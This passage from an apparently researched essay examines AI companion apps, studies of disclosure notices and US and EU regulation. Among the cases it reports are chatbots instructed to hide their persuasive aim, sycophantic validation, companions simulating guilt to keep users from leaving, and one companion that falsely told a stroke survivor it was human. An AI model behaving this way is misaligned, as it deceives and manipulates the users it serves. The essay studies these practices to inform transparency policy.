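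Users had no reliable way to learn why the removal had happened. On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority had ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes the removal as a response to that order. But Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder and chief executive, told Reuters that neither Italy nor investors had anything to do with it, and that she had wanted to set safety and ethical standards.

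Artem Rodichev and Kuyda also disagreed about why Replika had offered erotic role play. Rodichev, a former head of AI who had worked at the company for seven years, said that it put more emphasis on sexual content once it realised that this could increase subscriptions. Kuyda disputed that Replika had lured users with promises of sex, saying that it had never promised adult content and that customers had found their own way to conversations the app "wasn't originally built for". She acknowledged some short-lived advertisements for "NSFW" pictures and an experiment with "hot selfies", which she didn't consider sexual because the Replikas were not fully naked.

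Rodichev by then ran another chatbot company and Kuyda was defending hers, so neither was a neutral witness. But her denial doesn't fully answer his claim, since a company can avoid promising sex and still encourage it once it sells. The advertisements make his version plausible, as does the inclusion of romantic status in a $69.99 annual subscription. Tong's report includes no internal document that would settle the matter. In an authorship disclosure written in January 2023, the company would have had to say which of them was right, and a company might understandably prefer not to write one.

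De Freitas and colleagues measured the reaction in 12,793 posts on Replika forums from January and February 2023.

| Posts on Replika forums | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| All posts, per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts, per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts, per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.1%) | 321 (3.3%) |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |

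They also read 100 of the posts that their software had classed as sad. Sixty-five did express sadness, and 40 linked it to losing their Replika altogether. Some people were clearly grieving, but it's unclear from the posts how many users were, because people with a grievance post more. Even after the change, fewer than one post in a hundred mentioned mental health problems. On 24 March the company let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

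To test whether such a change can itself cause grief, the team asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. On a 100-point scale, mourning averaged 8 among those whose companion stayed the same and 51 among those whose companion turned cold. The results fit the team's explanation that people mourn because they feel a different companion has replaced the original. When the imagined company also offered to restore the old version, mourning after the cold update fell to 39.

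Oddly, the same offer raised mourning from 8 to 16 among people whose companion had not changed. The researchers suggest that the offer may have made them wonder whether something was different after all. The effect is small and the scenario was imaginary, but disclosing what a company can do to a companion may unsettle users even when the company has done nothing.

Another experiment, with 302 users, tested updates that made the companion more capable. The average mourning score was 14 with no change, 21 after an update that improved the companion's language skills, and 40 after one that let it be in love with more than 600 other users at once. A company therefore can't assume that users will welcome what its engineers consider an improvement, or that they will take a fact about how the service works as neutral information.

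The Replika episode doesn't prove, though, that learning about the company's control is what hurts users. Butterworth found out about that control and lost his partner's affection in the same week, and nearly everything he said about his grief concerned the loss. Telling Dana about Leo's timer, by contrast, wouldn't change Leo. The episode does show that the company's silence didn't protect users. They learned of its role anyway, at the worst moment, and had to work out the reasons from news reports and one another's posts.

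Users in later studies made similar complaints. Lee and colleagues' participants objected that companies changed models without explaining the changes, and Eom and colleagues drew remedies from their interviews that include notifying users of major model changes. So there is decent evidence that committed users want to hear about changes to their companions. It is much less clear whether they also want to hear why the companion was so affectionate to begin with.

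### Knowing and feeling at once

A participant in Lee and colleagues' study said she loved her companion "even knowing that he's not human and he doesn't love me back". She had no problem with this and called it logical. Yun and colleagues call this attitude pragmatic anthropomorphism, meaning that people treat an AI as a social partner because it suits them, while knowing that somebody engineered it. One of their participants still saw Day as an AI but stopped teasing it with absurd claims because it "felt like it was being mean to someone".

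Users respond differently to knowing that their companion is an AI. Some use the knowledge to keep their distance, like the man in Eom and colleagues' study who reminded himself that he was addressing a language model and made sure he could "always put it down". Others use it to protect the relationship. One of Lee and colleagues' participants excused strange replies as glitches "because he's a digital entity". Two others wrote in their companions' instructions that they knew the relationship was a simulation, so that the safety filters would not interrupt the story.

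Knowing this doesn't necessarily let people control their feelings. "I am not blind," said a ChatGPT user who told Eom and colleagues how emotionally dependent she was. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had decided to delete her companion app after an exam, but its farewell "made me second-guess everything". Eom and colleagues conclude that recognising a risk doesn't end use, and that this challenges policies that rely on informing people. But they interviewed only people who were still using companions, so they could hardly have found otherwise. Knowing that a companion is artificial seems to leave attachment mostly intact, but even in this sample, one participant had left Nomi altogether because its developers were hostile to people who reported problems.

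### Whether reminders can do harm

In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argued that reminding users that their companion is not human may achieve nothing if they already know it, and may even harm them. The Independent gives the paper's title as *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo dispute the assumption behind laws that require periodic reminders, which is that people will grow less dependent if they keep hearing that the companion can't feel.

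According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots become strongly attached even though they know they are talking to a chatbot. People also confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge them or gossip, and confiding is known to make people feel closer. Other work describes a "bittersweet paradox", in which users take comfort from a companion but are sad that it isn't human.

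The rest is conjecture, and the two researchers mostly mark it with words such as "may" and "could". They suggest that reminders might lead people to confide more and so become more attached. This is the weakest step, because people who confide in a machine for its discretion already know it is a machine, and hearing so again won't necessarily make them confide more. They also suggest that a reminder could make an isolated person feel more alone. That seems more likely, because a reminder can hurt without telling someone anything new, as it would if a widower were told every three hours that his wife is dead.

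Most seriously, they suggest that a reminder could prompt thoughts of suicide in someone who wants to join the companion in its own reality. One young person expressed this wish in a final message before dying by suicide. In Higley (2026), *Ask the expert*, Campos-Castillo adds that two teenagers who died had repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks, a phrase from an online community whose members try to move to alternate realities. She says it is unclear whether that interest led to risky chatbot use or whether outside stress and mental health struggles drove both. These cases justify caution about when to remind a person in distress, but they can't show that a reminder has caused a death. The researchers ask for studies of when to send reminders and when to pause them, not for an end to reminders.

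Only some of this carries over to authorship disclosure. The charge of uselessness mostly doesn't, since some of Day's users knew they were talking to an AI and still mistook a switch of strategy for an off day. The worry about confiding doesn't carry over easily either, because people open up to a machine that seems discreet, and a notice about the company would remind them that the company is present too. Chiu and Foote's participants withheld things when they thought about the company.

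The worry about distress also applies to telling users about company policy, and the distress may be greater. Dana already knows that Leo is an AI, so a reminder takes away nothing she believed, but learning that the company scheduled a message spoils one that may have been the best part of her day. But it also gives her someone to be annoyed with, while a reminder that Leo isn't human may only draw her attention to her own loneliness. We can only guess which reaction would be stronger.

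A notice's design and placement could matter as much as its content. One of Eom and colleagues' participants described how ChatGPT's tone changed when its safety system stepped in, and a blue badge appeared at the bottom of the reply. "I felt stigmatized just for having a feeling," the participant said. Another preferred the fixed banners on Google's Gemini, which didn't change the tone of the conversation. These are two opinions about safety messages rather than authorship notices, but they suggest keeping an explanation out of the character's replies and away from moments of distress.

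### Who is missing from these studies

Most of these participants took part because they cared about companion AIs. Eom and colleagues recruited only from Reddit communities for companion users and offered no payment. De Freitas and colleagues recruited 101 Replika users in Replika forums and found that they felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though less close than to a family member. In another of their surveys, which Replika's chief executive helped to post, 120 users expected to mourn their Replika more than a favourite app or car but less than a pet. These results describe devoted users, while Yun and colleagues' sample has the opposite limitation because its members were paid to talk to a companion they had not chosen.

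Forums can also influence what researchers ask. Lee and colleagues let moderators review their survey, and for two communities they dropped the questions about how human-like companions seem because of concerns that they implied AI is conscious. They also kept only 43 of 502 responses after removing spam and low-quality answers. Dropping the questions and filtering strictly were both reasonable, but they left a small sample and incomplete data on how human-like companions seem, the topic where beliefs matter most.

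Interviews with volunteers can show that some users hold a belief and how they reason from it, but not how common the belief is. They also leave out people who quit in anger, people who drifted away, and casual users who have never wondered why their companion said it missed them. These casual users may have the most to learn from an authorship disclosure, but they are the least likely to join a forum where a researcher would find them. Researchers could ask randomly chosen subscribers in a survey whether they think the company, the character or their own settings produced a message like Leo's, and whether they would want to be told.

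## Experiments on whether disclosure changes people's responses

A survey could show how many users want to know why a companion like Leo says he missed them, but it would take an experiment to find out whether knowing changes what they do. Researchers would randomly assign people to different notices about the same chatbot and compare the results. No published experiment appears to have tested a notice saying that a company designed a companion's affection to keep people using it, but researchers have tested notices about a chatbot's political aim, sponsors, flattery and supposed motives.

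### Disclosing a chatbot's instructions

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. They presented the chatbot as outreach from a campaign and used its system prompt to instruct it to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal that persuasion was its goal. Participants rated the policy on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation of two to six rounds.

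Every group used the same chatbot, and only the notices around the chat differed. One group saw no notices. Another saw a card for at least ten seconds explaining that they were talking to an AI chatbot, not a person, and a banner repeated this throughout the chat. The last group saw the same card with an added warning, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". Their card also named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted the main part of its system prompt and disclosed that it had been instructed to hide its aim.

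People who saw no notice moved an average of 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position. Those who saw only the AI label moved 13.1 points, and the researchers could rule out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Those who also saw the chatbot's purpose and instructions moved 6.3 points, about half as far. This reduction was modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores spread), but the estimates showed a reduction for all 60 policies.

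The AI label most likely failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, including the one with no label, 98% or 99% of people said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Nearly 98% of those who saw the label remembered it afterwards, so it didn't fail because people missed it.

This experiment bears most directly on authorship disclosure because its two cards differ in the same way as two things a company might tell Dana. She already knows that Leo is an AI, but not what somebody instructed him to do or why. The longer card added this kind of information.

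Knowing the purpose made people more critical but not measurably angrier. They argued back more in their heads, found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot 5 points colder on a 100-point scale. They didn't cut the conversation short, sending an average of 3.4 messages, compared with 3.0 in the group without a notice. But they judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign. A company that volunteered such a disclosure would therefore invite criticism that competitors that don't disclose would avoid.

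A similar notice about a companion might do less. The political chatbot was instructed to argue logically rather than appeal to emotion, so a sceptical listener could look for flaws in its evidence, but "I missed you" contains no argument to check. Much of the suspicion may also have come from learning that the chatbot had been instructed to conceal its aim. An honest notice about Leo could include that only if he had such instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't separate the effects of purpose, method and concealment, because everyone who read about one read about all three. They also warn that the effect may weaken as people get used to a notice. Their participants saw it before a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas Dana would see hers in an app she has opened most evenings for months.

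### Why a "Sponsored" label did less

An experiment on shopping seems to point the other way. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book, which they expected to receive. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a random choice would be sponsored about 20% of the time. Some readers used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a shopping assistant running on one of five leading models.

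| How people shopped | Share who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed the sponsored book first but described it neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to push sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to push sponsored books without being noticed | 40.7% |

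The warning and labels lowered the share by 5.7 points, too little to distinguish from chance. More than half the people who knew the chatbot would promote some books still chose a promoted one.

The labels may still have had some effect. Salvi and colleagues planned their study to detect differences of about ten points, and they tested the unlabelled chatbot in January and the labelled one in February. A rough calculation from their standard errors puts the true effect between a 12-point drop and a 1-point rise. Instructions to persuade had added 34 points to the share of people choosing sponsored books, so the labels may have removed up to a third of that influence, though the best estimate is a sixth. The card about purpose and instructions removed about half of the political chatbot's influence, and could have removed as little as a third. The two results conflict, but less than they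 would if the labels had removed none of the influence.

The wording probably explains part of the difference. "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" gives people a reason to doubt everything the chatbot says, whereas "Sponsored" describes only a book. Much of the book chatbot's persuasion consisted of describing the other books flatly or adding caveats, which the label doesn't disclose. People were more likely to choose the sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot did this more. Sometimes it even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The political chatbot couldn't explain its notice away, because the researchers didn't tell it which notice each person had seen.

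Participants' reactions to learning how the experiment worked support this explanation. After choosing a book, they could keep it or take a dollar instead. The researchers then described the whole experiment and let them reconsider. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points among people who had seen the labels, almost exactly as much as among people who hadn't. Participants evidently learned something from the description that they had not learned from the warning and labels.

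The tasks also differed. Someone with a view on taxes can resist a chatbot by keeping that view, but the shoppers had to choose a book, and many probably had no favourite in mind. The sponsored books were also a random selection from a list of well-liked titles, so people lost little by taking the chatbot's suggestion and may have been sensible to ignore the label.

When Leo's message arrives during dinner, Dana has a plan of her own to fall back on, like a person with a settled opinion. On an empty evening, she may enjoy the message, like a reader who is happy with a sponsored novel, and a notice might change nothing because she wouldn't want to change anything. A badge saying "contains engagement features" would resemble the "Sponsored" label. A sentence saying what the company told Leo to do, and why, would be closer to the notice that worked.

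### Warnings about flattery and bad motives

An experiment on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and flatter them, suggests that people's feelings are harder to protect than their opinions on policy. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss conflicts in their own lives with an AI system. A label reading "This chatbot is AI" had no detectable effect. Another label warned that the chatbot "may agree with you and validate you even when you are wrong". People who saw this warning trusted the chatbot less and thought it less objective, but the warning did not reliably change how much the chatbot influenced their belief that they were in the right or their willingness to repair the conflict.

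This is the best experimental evidence for critics who think companies should remove harmful behaviour instead of explaining it. Validation is close to what a companion offers, and it still influenced people after they had learned to distrust its source. Ibrahim and colleagues fear that such warnings give "a false sense of protection". But the label described only what the chatbot might do, not who had made it that way or what they gained. Readers could easily think the warning applied to other people's quarrels. It's an open question whether a label such as "we trained this chatbot to agree with you because people come back to chatbots that do" would have worked better.

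An older experiment did tell people about an AI's motives, although the descriptions were invented. Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues asked 310 people to try a mental health companion for about half an hour (*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, 2023). Beforehand, they told some participants that the AI cared about their wellbeing, others that it had no motives, and the rest that it was malicious and would try to deceive them. About half the participants talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early language model, and gave it these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

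| What people read about the chatbot | It is trustworthy | I felt a personal connection | I want to talk to it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cares about you | 5.1 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| It has no motives | 4.6 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| It is manipulative | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

Compared with the neutral description, the warning that the chatbot was manipulative lowered people's trust but barely changed their sense of connection or wish to return. The claim that it cared raised all three measures. Each group had only about 50 people, and the published tests compare all three groups at once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 44% of those who read that the AI was manipulative believed it, compared with 88% of those who read that it was caring.

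Participants were right to reject the claim that the chatbot was malicious, since every group used the same chatbot. A true statement about a company's timer might be easier to believe. Still, companion apps already describe their chatbots as caring, usually before the first message. Nomi, for example, promises "a soul". If people accept flattering descriptions more readily than suspicious ones, a later notice starts at a disadvantage.

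### When it matters that the chatbot is an AI

Telling people that they were talking to an AI had no detectable effect in the political and sycophancy experiments, but it did have an effect in a telephone experiment. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) describes a field experiment on YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform whose voice chatbot called 11,000 drivers to offer them work. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when the chatbot began by disclosing that it was a machine. They also hung up more often, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design* (September 2023).

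Some drivers probably learned from the notice that the voice was an AI, since a voice on the phone can pass for a person, whereas nearly everyone in the political experiment already knew. The drivers could also hang up at once. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of conversation, so they couldn't measure whether a notice discouraged people from starting one. An AI notice may therefore matter on a companion app's sign-up page or in a voice call from an unknown number, even if it has no effect on someone in Dana's position.

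The freight company also found a way to make up for the loss, by adding interjections and fillers such as "um" and "well" to the chatbot's speech. Drivers then responded more often, talked about 25% longer and were more willing to take the job. The gains were similar whether or not the chatbot disclosed what it was, and the company adopted the fillers. Freight calls are very different from companion relationships, but a companion company could do the same. If a notice reduced engagement, the company could make the character a little warmer to win it back. Requiring a notice without examining the character's behaviour would not prevent this.

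Disclosure may also make people like a chatbot less. In *COMPANIONSIM* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026), 628 Americans read simulated conversations and rated the chatbots in them. Some of the chatbots mentioned being an AI when it was relevant, with lines such as "I am an AI. I have access to a real-time internal clock". Readers liked these chatbots less and were less willing to rely on them for information, but affective trust, which includes willingness to confide in the chatbot, did not fall.

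This is weak evidence of how someone who has chosen a companion, as Dana chose Leo, would react to a disclaimer, because the raters were judging other people's chats and disliked affection. Chatbots that claimed a relationship with the user, in lines like "Well, my darling, some believe it fosters critical thinking", were rated lower on every measure. In a follow-up with 3,646 people in four countries, companionship behaviours in general made chatbots slightly less likeable.

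The studies hint that a disclosure is better placed outside the chatbot's replies. The disclaimers that readers disliked were in the replies themselves. In the political experiment, the AI label was on a card and a banner outside the replies, and it had no meaningful effect on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that placement was the reason, but an experiment could easily vary it.

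### An experiment on authorship disclosure

To test authorship disclosure directly, researchers would need the cooperation of a company whose companion app sends messages like Leo's. If they built their own companion, nobody would be earning money from it, so the most important part of the notice would be false. However, a company that agrees to take part may have less to hide than most.

The app's subscribers would use it as usual for a week while the researchers measured their attachment and habits. The researchers would then randomly assign the subscribers to four groups for three more weeks.

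| Group | What the app displays outside the chat | What the companion does |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | Nothing | Sends "I missed you" after eight hours of silence |
| AI notice | "Leo is an AI. He has no feelings." | The same |
| Authorship notice | "Leo is an AI. He has no feelings. We programmed him to write after eight hours of silence and say he missed you, because that brings people back." | The same |
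| Removal | Nothing | Sends no timed messages |

The two notices would look the same and appear at the same times, so any difference between the groups that see them would come from the added sentence and not from the interruption. The removal group would show whether explaining the message works as well as removing it. It might also show that removal hurts users, since Replika's users grieved when the company took away affection they were used to.

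The researchers would measure understanding by asking people each week who decided that Leo would send that message, and why. They should ask the same about something the company did not set, such as a trait Dana wrote into Leo's description. A good notice would help people recognize that the company set the timer, without convincing them that everything affectionate Leo says is a sales technique.

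Kirk and colleagues have already used questions that measure attachment. Every week, they asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "I felt connected to the AI during our conversations", and whether they were sad that the week's conversations were over. At the end, they announced that the servers would shut down and recorded who chose to say goodbye to the AI. This announcement worked for a month-long study, but it would be cruel to make it to someone who has had the same companion for two years.

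To measure distress, the trial should track mood, loneliness and guilt. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* predicts that a companion's pleading will keep people talking longer if they are more attached, and that the people who let a companion replace human company will be those who feel responsible for it. If so, a notice might matter most to the people it is most likely to upset. Questions about enjoyment and absorption in the story would show how much the notice detracts from the experience for everyone else.

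Time spent on the app is hard to interpret because people might stay longer to enjoy themselves or to argue with Leo about the timer. In the farewell experiments, some angry volunteers stayed to object. It would help to ask everyone in the first week how much time they want to spend on the app and then measure how far they exceed it. The logs should also record who answers the timed messages, who turns off notifications and who cancels. Someone who quits because of the notice has responded to it, so the researchers should keep her in the results.

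If the authorship notice brought people closer to their own plans without making them feel worse, companies would have little excuse for leaving it out. If people understood the notice but overshot their plans just as much, while the removal group did not, the case for removing the behaviour would be much stronger. A follow-up four weeks after the trial, the interval used in the earlier comparison of companions with word games, would show whether people remembered the explanation and whether any change had lasted.

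The number of people needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Let $d$ be that effect in standard deviations. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.842)^2}{d^2}$$

people, where 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.842 from the chance of detection. For $d = 0.2$, slightly less than the effect of the political chatbot's purpose card, this gives about 393 people per group, or 1,572 in all. Halving the effect quadruples the number, so a notice that shifted attachment by only 0.1 standard deviations would require about 1,570 people in each group. Comparing the notice's effect on strongly and weakly attached users would also take about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

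Showing that a notice does not cause distress takes more people than finding out whether it has an effect, because a small study can miss real harm. The trial would need about 429 people per group to have the same 80% chance of ruling out a change in distress of more than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, if the notice is harmless. Allowing for a fifth of participants to drop out, it would have to recruit about 2,150 in total. That is realistic, since Kirk and colleagues ran their month-long trial with nearly as many.

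Even a trial of that size couldn't rule out that reminders might endanger a few isolated people. If none of the 429 people who read the authorship notice came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.7%, or 7,000 people on an app with a million users. The trial should exclude anyone in acute crisis and include a plan for stopping early. A company that introduced such a notice would need to keep monitoring for harm long after the trial ended.

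## What regulators and courts require

A company like the one behind Leo has little reason to volunteer a notice about its timer, but a law could require one. Several governments now require companion apps to tell at least some users that they are talking to an AI. No law in the comparison below appears to require the apps to explain who set a companion's feelings, or why. The general US ban on deceiving consumers might partly fill that gap, but no agency or court seems to have applied it to a companion's affection yet.

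### A study, a complaint and no case

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, has studied companion chatbots and received complaints about them. It can force a company to change its product only through an enforcement case, though people often describe the studies and complaints as "FTC action" too.

In September 2025, the FTC began the study by ordering Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and what they tell users about features and risks. A full answer from xAI could reveal who approved Ani's jealousy and what its purpose was, but that answer would go to the agency, not to Ani's users. The study also concentrates on children and teenagers, and Replika's developer, Luka, did not receive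 an order.

The agency can go to court if a company ignores such an order, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025). It doesn't use the answers for law enforcement, though they can influence which cases it brings later. Commissioner Mark Meador called chatbots "products like any other" and wanted the agency to act if later inquiries showed that companies had broken the law.

These studies often take years. In June 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, still described the report as forthcoming, according to *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026). He hoped it would give lawmakers firmer evidence than anecdotes and high-profile incidents. The agency does not appear to have published the report by early December.

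Three outside organisations went further than the FTC in January 2025, when they sent it a 67-page complaint accusing Luka of deceptive marketing, faked testimonials and manipulative sales tactics that took advantage of vulnerable users, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026). The complaint comes close to the concern about Leo because it treats emotional design and selling as parts of the same practice. But its claims are only accusations, and the FTC doesn't have to act on them.

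Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026) also pressed the FTC in a letter describing a man whose concentration had suffered after a stroke. His AI companion repeatedly assured him that it was a real person and gave him a fake address where they could meet. Unlike Dana, who knows that Leo is an AI, some users plainly need to be told that their companion is one.

The FTC has brought AI cases against companies for overstating what an AI-text detector, a "robot lawyer", a facial recognition system and a weapons scanner could do. No case about a companion's expressed feelings appears to have followed the study or the Replika complaint.

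### Would a hidden order to act jealous count as deception?

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The agency's test for deception dates from a 1983 policy statement, which Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, quote at length. It has three parts:

1. The company says something, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers.
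2. A consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would be misled.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do about the product.

If a company aims a product at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A company that advertises to lonely people therefore can't defend itself by arguing that someone who isn't lonely would not have been misled.

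Ani's jealousy is a weak basis for a deception case. When she shouts at a user for mentioning another woman, he knows he is talking to a character, so she doesn't mislead him about a fact. xAI could be deceiving him by not disclosing that it instructed the model to act jealous. But Ani came with a ready-made personality, and a reasonable user would probably assume that the company wrote it. He might not guess that the company gains from her jealousy, if it does, but the leaked prompt doesn't state that purpose. An FTC lawyer would need internal documents or test results to build a much stronger case.

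Dana's case is stronger because she reasonably assumed that Leo's longing came with the setting she picked, and the app didn't tell her otherwise. To show that this mattered, the FTC would need to find that people like her would have switched off the messages, left earlier or cancelled if they had known.

The agency would probably also need evidence of what users believe. According to Szóka and colleagues, it can sometimes presume that an omission misleads people, for example about health or safety, but otherwise has to prove what consumers expected. The experiment in which a purpose notice halved a political chatbot's influence suggests that such facts can matter, but it is weak evidence of how companion users would behave. A survey of subscribers would be more useful to a court.

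The FTC would have a much easier case if a company had itself made a false statement. For example, a help page might describe timed messages as "just a check-in" while internal documents name retention as their only purpose. The FTC normally presumes that an express claim is material, so it would need less evidence about users' assumptions. Replika uses that phrase, but there is no public evidence that its internal documents contradict it.

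The FTC can also pursue practices that are unfair without being deceptive. According to EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A small harm to many people can be substantial. The FTC brings such cases when a seller "takes advantage of an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decision making", a phrase EPIC quotes.

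A company can't necessarily cure unfairness with a notice, which would suit critics who think that knowing about a guilty feeling doesn't stop it. A plea that appears whenever someone opens the cancellation page looks like an unfair obstacle to cancelling. The company would reply that users can close the app and that many of them enjoy a dramatic character. That reply is fairly good for an ordinary evening message but weaker at the cancellation page, where the user has already shown that she wants to cancel.

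### Fake admirers on Match.com

The nearest well-known precedent is from online dating. In 2019 the FTC sued Match Group, which owns Match.com, over emails telling non-paying members that somebody was interested in them, when they had to subscribe to see who it was. According to the FTC, Match had already flagged many of these admirers as probable fraudsters and was withholding their messages from paying members until it had checked them. By the agency's count, people bought 499,691 subscriptions over about two years within a day of receiving an email about one of these suspect messages.

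Apps that put a companion's intimate message behind a paywall similarly combine apparent affection with a request for money. In Match, the FTC argued that a false impression of romantic interest is material because it leads people to pay. But Match's members thought a sincere person had written to them. Dana doesn't believe this about Leo, but she is mistaken about why she received the message.

The case is also a weaker precedent than its facts suggest, because the FTC never won its claim about the love-interest emails. A federal judge dismissed that claim in 2022 under Section 230, which protects websites from liability for content that other people supply. Match agreed in 2025 to pay $14 million to settle the remaining claims, which concerned a subscription guarantee, cancellation and billing disputes.

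A companion company might find it harder to use Section 230 as a defense, because its own software generates the affectionate messages, often under its own instructions. Courts have yet to settle how far the law protects AI output. An older FTC case avoids this difficulty because the company created the content itself. In 2014 JDI Dating paid $616,165 to settle charges that it had invented profiles and sent computer-generated messages from them to get free members to upgrade. Companion companies also invent the characters that message users, but JDI had passed its characters off as people.

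### The proposal on steered AI

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that could cover Leo if read broadly. The FTC (2026) presented it as a response to companies that distort AI answers for "undisclosed ideological objectives". President Trump had ordered the agency to address state laws that require changes to truthful AI output, and a Colorado law on AI discrimination was its main target.

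Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) quotes the proposed policy's central claim that companies are likely to deceive consumers if they "steer the outputs of their AI systems toward unexpected objectives" and away from the users' own, without adequate disclosure. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the company's reasons don't matter, so steering for profit is treated the same as steering for a political aim. Honest technical errors don't count as steering.

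A company can avoid liability by telling users that its aim differs from what they expect, but disclosing this in its terms of service or once in fine print is not enough. The further the aim departs from users' expectations, the more prominent the notice has to be. Under a passage reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company would have to make clear that it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested". For a companion AI, this would come close to telling users that company policy shapes the affection it expresses.

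The FTC wrote the proposal about accuracy and ideology, so applying it to companions is an inference, though one with some support. Dana's objective is company and romance, but the app steers Leo towards getting her to return. The proposal lists "relationships" among the uses for which consumers have learned to trust AI. In Inside Privacy's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy* (2026), lawyers at Covington read the proposal as covering "ideological or other objectives".

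A serious obstacle, though, is that the FTC's theory begins with a promise of truthful answers, which Dana didn't ask Leo for. The proposal accepts that users may want inaccurate output for creative or entertainment purposes, and much of what a romantic companion produces fits that description. "I missed you" would probably be allowed as fiction. The decision to send it when Dana has been away for eight hours is harder to excuse, because she asked for a story and the timing serves the company's marketing. A court could accept that distinction between the message and its timing, but the FTC hasn't drawn it.

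Even if adopted, the statement would only explain how the FTC interprets Section 5. It would not create new law, and a judge could disagree with the FTC's interpretation. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the agency gave no date for a final version.

### What the companion laws require

Lawmakers have written rules specifically for companions, mostly to tell people that the companion isn't human and to respond when they mention suicide.

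| Law | Identity disclosure | Authorship disclosure | Ban on manipulative retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (in force since January 2026) | Yes, if a reasonable person could take the chatbot for a human; regular reminders for known minors | No | No |
| New York's companion law (in force since November 2025) | Yes, at the start and every three hours | No | No |
| Washington, HB 2225 (from January 2027) | Yes, with more frequent notices for minors | No | Yes, for minors |
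| EU AI Act | Yes, unless it is obvious | No | Only for manipulation likely to cause significant harm |

California's SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. Companies must tell adults that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human, so an app that already makes this plain may not have to tell them anything more. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is artificial and suggest that they take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation without waiting for a regulator to act.

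An earlier draft of SB 243 would have limited unpredictable rewards and other techniques for increasing engagement, but legislators removed those limits before passing the bill. California returned to the subject in 2026 with SB 300, which includes measures against manipulative engagement and emotional dependence. Mills reports that the new bill cleared an Assembly committee in August.

New York's law requires a notice whether or not the user could be fooled. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and again every three hours if the conversation continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law defines a companion partly as a system that asks unprompted questions about the user's emotions, so the legislature evidently had messages like Leo's in mind. But the notice only has to state that the user isn't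 communicating with a human, so Dana could read it every evening without learning about the timer.

Washington's HB 2225, enacted in March 2026, comes much closer to covering the behaviour documented in the farewell study. It bars companies from using manipulative techniques to prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a companion, such as prompting the minor to come back for emotional support, or simulating loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the minor tries to end a chat or delete an account. The message "I missed you, where were you?" could break that rule if Leo sent it to a 15-year-old, but it would still be lawful to send it to Dana without an explanation.

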